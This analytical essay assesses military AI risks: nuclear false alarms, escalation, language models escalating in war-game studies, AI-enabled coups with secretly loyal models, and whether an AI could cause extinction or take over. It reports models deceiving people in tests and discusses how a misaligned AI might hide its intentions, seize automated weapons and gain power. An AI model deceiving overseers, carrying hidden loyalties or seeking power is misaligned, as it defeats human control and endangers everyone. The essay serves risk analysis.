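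ARI cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude, a language model, in Operation Absolute Resolve, the 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also cites reports that they used Claude within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, where AI reportedly helped them strike targets faster than people could have alone. They may have used Claude within Maven to summarise intelligence or to rank targets, so it is unclear how much the model influenced any particular strike.

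The Iran campaign also included targeting errors, and in March a group of senators pressed Hegseth about the bombing of a school. The AI used in the campaign may not have caused these errors, since people misidentify targets too. But an officer who has to approve many more targets a day has less time to catch mistakes made by either people or AI.

Weapons that choose their own targets have been in use for decades. Warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, for more than 40 years. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 weapon systems in service that could select and attack targets without an operator. Older systems such as Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident. Newer ones learn from examples and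 can fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. For instance, software trained on overhead images of Houston would work less well over Russia or Germany.

The Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

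### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to such weapons' use of force.

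The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sent armed drones to destroy any tanks in one valley during the next two hours could meet the standard, provided that the drones stopped or asked for instructions when they could not stay within those limits. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) therefore overstates the directive's requirements when it describes them as mandating human involvement in all operational use of AI.

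A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They check that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before it enters service, they also check that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

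Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming weapons or other equipment;
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive therefore does not cover much of the AI that could contribute to a larger war. It excludes cyber tools. A program that recommends targets but leaves the choice to a person does not need the senior review, even if the person has very little time to choose. It also applies only to the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in drone operations abroad, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

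In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law. The bill would also require that people have a way to stop each system and that failures and near misses be recorded. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

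Countries at UN talks in November agreed to work towards regulations on autonomous weapons by 2028, but made no firm commitment to limit them. Russia's opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### How AI could contribute to a nuclear false alarm

Few states seem interested in letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, according to Maas and colleagues. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system kept a few people in the launch process. AI is more likely to be used before a launch decision, when it might combine radar and satellite data, estimate whether an attack is under way, or list possible responses. People would still decide, but they would rely on evidence that software had selected and summarised.

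A very accurate warning system can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose sensors register a million events that might be missile launches, and only one is a real attack. If an AI system detects every attack and mistakes one in 10,000 harmless events for an attack, it will raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. An officer who knew only that the system classified 99.99% of events correctly might conclude that almost every alarm was real.

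The table shows how the result changes if a second detector has to agree, or if real attacks become more likely.

| Set-up, per million events | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Two detectors that share one false alarm in ten | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| One detector, when one event in 1,000 is an attack | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

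A second detector almost solves the problem if its errors are unrelated to the first's. But two AI systems trained on similar data might share many errors, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seemed. The last row shows why an officer should take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis. However, nobody knows the true odds of an attack, and frightened leaders could easily overestimate them.

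False alarms have happened without AI. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it. In 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack.

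AI might have recognised that sunlight caused the 1983 alarm, and fewer false alarms would be a good reason to use it. But nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test a warning system on simulations and missile trials. A system that merged all the sensor data into one assessment could also make it harder for officers to check the original data, as they did in 1979, especially if they had lost the habit.

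Annett and Giordano, of the National Defense University, describe how such habits disappear. People question a system less once it has proved fast and consistent, and they gradually move from making decisions to supervising them. Operators would come to trust an AI that had correctly identified thousands of test launches. They would then have to doubt it on the one occasion when it mistook something else for an attack, with perhaps a few minutes to decide.

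AI could also cause a mistaken launch from outside the nuclear command system. Maas and colleagues describe several ways this might happen:

- AI in a supporting system, such as a power grid or an intelligence database, could fail and disrupt nuclear command.
- False information made with AI could convince leaders that a rival was preparing to attack. A third country might spread it deliberately to start a war between two others.
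- A state could use AI to hack a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and its owner might take this for the start of a nuclear attack.
- Leaders might overestimate a rival's AI and rush a decision, even if the rival had never deployed the system they feared.

None of this requires superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Rapid self-improvement could still increase the danger indirectly, because a state that feared losing its missiles to a better-equipped rival might prepare to launch them on warning of an attack.

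### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. Britain pledged in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, and that August it made a similar commitment with the United States and France, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese white paper called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", which is broader but less specific.

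Attempts to turn these promises into a wider agreement failed in 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support at the spring review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea. According to InDepthNews, only Russia opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and negotiators then removed it. The conference still ended without an agreed document (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*).

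At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

The Senate committee's bill would go further than a promise by banning the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

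Bans on automated launch are worth having, but few governments want to automate launch, and the bans would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false AI warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends measures that address this danger more directly, including independent reviews of systems close to nuclear command, tests of how people work with them, and records that investigators can check. Governments could apply such measures to warning and planning software without a treaty.

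### Escalation at machine speed

Two simple programs reacting to each other can produce extreme results that neither owner wants. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, while the other set its price slightly below its rival's. Each increase led to another, and the price eventually passed $23 million.

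A military version needs only rules for retaliation. Suppose each side's system answers an attack by firing one and a half times as many missiles as it just received. If the first attack is a single missile, the tenth reply will be a salvo of about 58. Leaders would have ten hours to stop the fighting before it reached that point if commanders took an hour to approve each reply, but less than four minutes if software replied every 20 seconds. That may not be long enough to find out who fired first.

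Software far simpler than today's language models could cause this kind of escalation, without superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. More capable AI could even reduce the danger if it identified a clash as accidental and held fire. But each side would have to trust its system to wait while the other side's weapons were in the air.

Physical weapons limit how fast a conflict can escalate, because missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of ammunition. Cyberattacks face fewer such limits. Many automatic weapons in service are defensive, and shooting down a missile is less likely to provoke retaliation than attacking a base.

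Most military accidents do not lead to wider conflict. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran did not widen its conflict with the United States, but its leaders had days to decide how to respond. They would not have had that time if automated forces had already retaliated.

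Stock exchanges handle a similar problem by halting trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt a battle. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving every suggestion by reflex, but it is far too short to check a target or consider how a rival government would react. A much longer delay for strikes on early-warning radars and command centres would do more to prevent a nuclear crisis.

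### Language models in war games

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of countries. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country. The simulation lasted 14 turns, which represented 14 days, and the models chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each simulation started with either an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the researchers scored how far each country escalated.

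All five models in the study escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which explained one nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

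Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action. The chosen action could differ from the announced one, so the models could bluff.

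At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning a large attack on the rival's homeland, but such attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually lost when a game had no fixed end, but it became much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

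The deadline's effect supports the common objection that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. A model given a list of nuclear options and told to win may treat the task as a contest, and different instructions could lead to a different outcome. Language models are also trained on many novels and strategic essays about nuclear crises, in which peaceful compromise may be less common than in reality.

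Another objection is that a model that recognises a simulation has no reason to hold back, because nobody dies in it. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with Claude Mythos 5 weakens this objection, because telling the model that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often. But that experiment involved a different model and a software project, so it doesn't show that a model would recommend a real nuclear strike.

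Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne had people play the same games. Human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games, so the 95% figure cannot show that AI is more willing to use them than people are. Real leaders have been far more cautious and have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams had broadly similar overall strategies but often differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it.

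When the models simulated a discussion before deciding, the imaginary players were implausibly polite and rarely argued. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the choices made. This is a serious weakness in a planning tool, because officers often use war games to find out how different kinds of people might react.

These experiments are better as evidence against relying on a model's advice than as forecasts of war. Armed forces are far more likely to use AI to advise leaders than to replace them. A more useful experiment would have experienced officers play the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, and measure whether the advice changed what they did.

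### Armed forces that need few soldiers

Rulers need many people to carry out violence for them, and some of those people refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always prevent violence. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

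Automation could weaken this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A common rule of thumb for controlling a hostile population is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so a country of 50 million would require a force of one million. If each person could supervise 100 armed robots, 10,000 people would be enough, and a dictator could choose them for their loyalty.

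*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person, in a way that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive use of the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

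None of these requires superintelligence, but they do require AI and robots that can do much more of an army's work than today's can. Current drones depend on crews, mechanics and drivers, any of whom could stop working. Recursive self-improvement could bring capable replacements for these people sooner and widen the gap between those with the best AI and everyone else. It could also spread a secret loyalty, because a model with one might train the same loyalty into the successors it helps to build.

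An automated army would also be useful to a misaligned AI system. Without one, the system would have to persuade or pay soldiers, or build its own weapons, to use force against people. If one model controlled thousands of weapons, taking over that model might be enough. The AI would need to plan better than human coup leaders, since it would have to hide its intentions and then keep the weapons supplied and repaired.

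*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup or a hostile AI. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, who would also have less power over them. Each step in replacing people with AI might be popular because it would save money or keep soldiers out of danger. If the process became irreversible, it could be an existential catastrophe even though nobody planned it.

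This argument may overstate how much freedom depends on soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. But it did not replace its soldiers with machines that would obey any order, and a government with an automated army would be much harder to remove. Election results and court rulings can also restrain rulers who don't need their citizens' labour, as long as someone will enforce them.

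Engineers could also design military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, and that no single official control it. A robot that reliably rejected unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than frightened conscripts would. Armed forces could buy AI from several companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not affect every weapon.

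These safeguards depend on governments wanting them. A ruler planning a coup would try to remove them, and even a government with no such plans may dislike a weapon that can refuse orders. The Pentagon has argued against Anthropic's limits on the grounds that elected governments should decide how to use AI within the law. That is reasonable as long as the law still binds the government. It is hard to design a weapon that would refuse to take part in a coup without also letting a company or a faulty model overrule legitimate orders.

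### Which military AI could cause a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues compared the risks of autonomous weapons with those of combining AI with nuclear weapons. They defined a global catastrophe as an event or series of connected events that kills at least one million people in several regions of the world within a few years. They concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause one in the near future, and that combining AI with nuclear weapons was considerably more dangerous.

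Price alone would not prevent a massacre by drones. One estimate assumes that small armed drones cost $100 each and kill their target half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million, or $40 million if the figure is doubled to cover delivery. At the same rates, killing a million people would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

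They put more weight on production as an obstacle. A 2019 forecast expected the world's armed forces to buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, while consumers bought around five million drones in 2020. The forecast was far too low. Ukraine alone made more than a million small attack drones in 2024, so production is a weaker obstacle than it seemed in 2023.

Delivery and defence remain serious obstacles to a mass drone attack. Small drones have a short range, so an attacker would have to move millions of them close to cities in several regions without anyone noticing. Jamming, nets and guns already stop many drones in Ukraine. Alexey Turchin, whom Maas and colleagues cite, thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if they became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, armed forces adopted them for strategic attack and more advanced AI arrived late. Even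 then, he considers them unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

Maas and colleagues leave open some less studied dangers, such as drones that spread biological weapons and automated forces that carry out genocide within a country. A regime could kill a million of its own people without the long-range delivery systems needed for a worldwide attack. In that case, the absence of soldiers who might refuse orders could matter more than the number of drones.

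Nuclear weapons avoid most of these obstacles because governments have already built them and the means to deliver them. One can kill hundreds of thousands of people, and a false alarm or a misunderstood cyberattack could lead to the use of many. The chapter gives no probability for this and excludes risks from future AGI. It also found no evidence in 2023 that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyber weapons. Several companies' models have since broken into real systems during tests, which makes an AI-assisted attack on nuclear command more plausible.

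The chapter's ranking is still convincing, because AI could help cause a nuclear catastrophe just by making a mistake, whereas drones would have to do all the killing themselves. But a nuclear war on that scale could fall far short of human extinction.

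## Could an AI actually kill everyone?

An AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons alone. Researchers who looked for physical ways an AI could do it could not rule out engineered disease or the mass release of powerful greenhouse gases. Either would require abilities that no current AI has. People could permanently lose control to an AI with far fewer deaths, and an AI that already ruled people would have no need to kill them quickly.

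The main study of the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published at RAND in May 2025. They started from extinction and worked backwards to what an AI would have to do to cause it. They did not count disasters that left survivors, even if billions died or civilisation ended. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

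In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. They expected people to be too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for any available weapon to kill them all. They examined three threats that many people already regard as existential.

| Route | Finding | Weakest step |
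|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | There are too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but the team could not say how likely | Reaching communities that cut themselves off |
| Greenhouse gases | A real extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Making enormous quantities before anyone intervenes |

### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

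An AI might start a nuclear war by misleading leaders or taking over launch systems, but the size of the world's arsenals would limit the damage. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, about a fifth of them retired. Killing all 8.2 billion people directly would require each warhead to kill nearly 700,000. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 140,000 by the end of 1945. Many modern warheads are far more powerful, but billions of people live in villages and small towns that no warhead would hit.

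Famine after a nuclear war could kill many more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between India and Pakistan that put 47 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would leave about 2.5 billion people without food by the end of the second year. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would kill some 360 million people directly and leave about 5.3 billion without food by the same point.

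Those figures are for a world of 6.7 billion people, so at least a billion would survive even the larger war. The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food but share what they have efficiently at home. Deaths could be higher if they shared it less efficiently, but they could also be much lower. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. The two groups disagree about how much fuel would burn.

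Even if famine killed 99% of people, 82 million would remain. Vermeer therefore expects some people to survive a nuclear winter and perhaps rebuild. He also argues that the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, or produce as much ash as the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. But a smaller disaster might still be enough to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

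RAND's earlier *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, left more doubt about whether people would survive. It warned that a nuclear war could kill billions indirectly and that severe ecological damage could end in extinction. Moon worked on the nuclear part of that assessment and on the 2025 study. The two are compatible, since the 2024 assessment says only that extinction might happen and the 2025 study judges it unlikely. But both depend on how ecosystems would respond to years of cold and darkness, which is much harder to predict than the effects of a blast.

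### Engineered disease

Natural plagues have never come close to killing everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread it around the world quickly. They still thought extinction would be hard to cause, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

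| Share of people killed | Survivors, from 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99995% | 4,100 |

The totals can mislead, because it also matters where the survivors live. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors and a town of 20,000 would have two. Many of these groups would be too small to last unless they found one another. But a few thousand people on an island that the disease never reached would still have their families, farms and doctors.

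A disease also kills only the people who catch it. If one killed everyone it infected but never reached one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. Extinction therefore depends less on how deadly a disease is than on whether it reaches people who are trying to avoid it. Communities would isolate themselves once they saw the disease spreading, and the AI would have to find them and kill the people in them some other way.

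An AI trying to kill everyone would have to do it while the world that supported it was collapsing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND study's warning that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" after enough deaths. An AI that released a disease today would probably lose its electricity before it could hunt down the survivors. Capable robots could change that. The RAND team thought an AI would need either robots or human helpers even to carry out the first attack.

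The study could not establish whether disease is a likely extinction risk. This is a weaker conclusion than finding that people would survive, and it does not rule out a catastrophe short of extinction. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be far easier to cause than one that killed everyone.

### Greenhouse gases

Vermeer and his colleagues did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes every year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live.

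This scenario came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis. According to The Sociable, the study calls it a "true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. A government with enough factories could attempt it without AI. The amount of gas required is also uncertain, because the calculation concerns a climate far hotter than any people have observed.

The hardest part would be making that much gas without anyone stopping it. If the AI needed 300 million tonnes and had 30 years, it would have to make 10 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. If just 1% of the AI's yearly output leaked, that would be nearly eight times the CFC-11 release.

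Scientists would probably notice, but governments would then have to find and close the factories. They would have years to do it in this example. An AI that had already taken over the governments would have much less need for secrecy.

### Combined attacks

A real attacker could combine methods. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the RAND team points out that a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres. The first disaster would also leave fewer people, and they would be poorer and less able to cope with another disaster, even a natural one.

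If two disasters each killed 99.9% of people at random, about 8,200 people would survive both. In practice, more would probably survive, because the same people would tend to survive each time. A remote island with its own food, for example, is a good place to sit out either a pandemic or a nuclear war. Combining methods would therefore help an attacker most if the second could reach people who had escaped the first, as extreme heating might.

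### Four things the AI would need

The study concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of these:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover its plan;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Current AI is much closer to meeting some of these requirements than others. Models have deceived people in tests and broken into real computer systems, but none could run a power station, repair a data centre and make replacement chips with no human workers. That makes progress towards the fourth requirement the most useful warning sign. Governments could track how long the machines behind an AI system would keep working if people stopped maintaining them. A company that automated mines, chip factories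 and power supply would remove one of the main physical reasons for an AI to keep people alive.

The objective of killing everyone could come from people rather than from the AI itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts worry both about people using very powerful AI as a weapon and about people losing control of it. A cult or a dictator who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective, the money and some of the physical access, but would still need a way to kill the survivors after their own followers had died.

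The first requirement may also be too strict. The RAND team thought none of its scenarios could lead to extinction by accident. Yet people have wiped out many species without meaning to, by clearing the land those species lived on. An AI that kept covering the Earth with power plants and data centres could do the same to people if it didn't care whether they survived. Extinction would then be a side effect of some other aim rather than the AI's objective. This would be much slower than a pandemic, and people would surely resist it, so the AI would still need the other three abilities.

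The finding about intent counts strongly against the common idea that a military AI could cause human extinction by mistake. A targeting error or a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but nothing in the study suggests that either could kill everyone by itself.

Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the gases that heat the planet most, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research. He opposes shutting down AI development because people want its benefits. His opposition depends on how he weighs a small or unknown chance of extinction against those benefits, so someone could accept all his physical arguments and still favour a pause.

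### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND's study looks for the wrong event. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule, and instead show enough force to end resistance. Once an AI had ended resistance worldwide, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

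The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate people's beliefs, or steal money and use it to hire them.

The RAND study does not prove that humanity is safe. Most of the weak steps in the table above are weak because people would be fighting back. An AI that already ruled the world could build its robots first, search every island at leisure and run chemical plants in the open. It also wouldn't need a sudden attack. If it limited women to one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and a population of 8.2 billion would fall to about 4,000 after 21 generations, or roughly 600 years.

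But the Rotterdam example leaves out most of what the conquest required. The bombing came after days of fighting against a German ground invasion, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities too. The occupation then depended on soldiers and on Dutch officials who kept working. It ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. An AI could make its control permanent only if no outside power could defeat it, and some of those powers would have nuclear weapons. An AI that did not need to kill everyone would still need to defeat everyone, and the argument does not show that this would be easy.

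The reply also treats an AI escaping human control as the same thing as an AI gaining power over people. Copies of a model spreading across stolen computers would be outside human control, but people could go on running their countries while they tried to shut the copies down. The Observatory's argument applies only after an AI has gained power over people, which is a much larger step than escaping.

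A ruling AI would also have to kill people who could no longer threaten it, or neglect them until they died out. A commenter on the Observatory's post argues that killing a population is easy for anyone who controls it, as past genocides show. That supports the claim that such an AI could cause extinction, but is little help in judging whether it would.

Permanent subjection to an AI would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, whether or not it ended in extinction. Extinction is certainly permanent, but no one could be sure that subjection was. A regime that seemed likely to last forever might break down after a century, so people living under it would have some reason to keep looking for a way out.

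The RAND study and the Observatory therefore address different questions. The RAND study gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could kill everyone while people still held most of the power, but it did not examine takeover by other means, so it gives almost no reason to doubt that an AI could take that power. Estimating the total existential risk requires answering both questions.

### Can people list a superintelligence's options?

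The Observatory also objects that three researchers cannot predict what something vastly smarter than they are would do. The study gives no reason why an AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases.

Failing to find an extinction method among three candidates is weak evidence that no method exists. History supports this up to a point. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Even a committee of the best scientists alive in 1930 would have missed the atomic bomb if they had listed every way to destroy a city.

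However, some of the study's obstacles would apply even to methods nobody has thought of. To kill everyone, a weapon would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar stations, or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Spreading anything around the world takes time and energy, and a machine has to get its materials from somewhere. A more intelligent system could not remove these limits, which come from geography and physics, although it may find ways to work within them using fewer resources than people expect.

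The objection that a superintelligence would think of something becomes untestable when someone uses it to answer every obstacle. If it is the answer to a critic who points out that islands would isolate themselves, then no discovery about islands, diseases or robots could count against the claim that an AI could kill everyone. The same reasoning would also support the claim that a superintelligence could travel faster than light. The objection can justify caution about RAND's conclusion, but it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is.

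A testable version would specify an ability and what should appear before it. For example, someone might predict that within ten years of matching the best engineers, AI will design machines that can build complete copies of themselves from raw materials without human help. Observers could watch for partial successes, and the prediction would fail if the machines kept needing parts that only people could make. One reader of the Observatory's post asked for something similar, saying that a critic should first give a strategy that RAND had missed.

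RAND's hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, has a similar weakness. It is hard to see what would be conclusive short of an actual extinction. The researchers found one scenario they called a true threat and another they could not rule out, yet Vermeer presents the overall result as fairly reassuring. A better hypothesis would set a standard in advance, such as a plan in which engineers agree that every step is physically possible.

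Moon has since worked on an approach that uses mathematical models of populations and ecosystems instead of starting from a list of attacks. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from these models. Ecologists can sometimes tell that a new species will displace an old one from how fast it grows and what it consumes, without predicting how any particular animal will die. The same kind of reasoning might work for AI systems that compete with people for energy or land. The indicators also have limits, and researchers have no past case of AI displacing people to check them against.

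### AI beside other global risks

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. In RAND's 2024 assessment, Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues compared AI with five other such risks. This table includes all of them except climate change.

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
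| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Global devastation, possibly extinction | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes |
| Supervolcano | Ecological damage, deaths and unstable societies | Once in about 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, poor on their global effects |
| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
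| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death | Natural pandemics will increase | Good for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones |
| AI | Makes other disasters worse; people may lose power | Deeply uncertain | Very little |

Natural hazards are the easiest to compare because their rates can be estimated from past events. At those rates, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the next 30 years is about 0.2%, and the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth is about three in a million. AI has no comparable record of past events, and its risk is "deeply uncertain", which means that experts don't know, or can't agree on, which model to use, what the odds are or how to value the outcomes. Such a risk could turn out to be larger or smaller than all the others.

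Willis and colleagues saw AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, since software has no physical effect of its own. It might help a terrorist make a disease, or it might mislead a general during a crisis. They were much more sceptical about AI taking over the world. They found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years, and complained that nobody had explained what a vastly capable AI would do to cause a global catastrophe.

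The 2025 study was a serious attempt to answer that complaint, and Lathrop, who had helped write the 2024 chapter on AI, co-wrote it. The 30-year judgement has held up less well. It rested partly on doubts that such capable AI would arrive, and METR has since found that AI is speeding up research at a leading laboratory. That finding makes very capable AI more likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't make people on islands any easier to reach.

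The 2024 assessment proposed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to withdraw a faulty system. It proposed nothing for recovering from one because it considered the possible disasters too poorly defined. The later study weakens that reason. Two of its three routes involve nuclear war and disease, and for nuclear war the assessment already recommends shelters and stores of food and medicine. Those would help survivors whether a person or an AI had started the war, but they would do little against an AI that had already won and had time to look for them.

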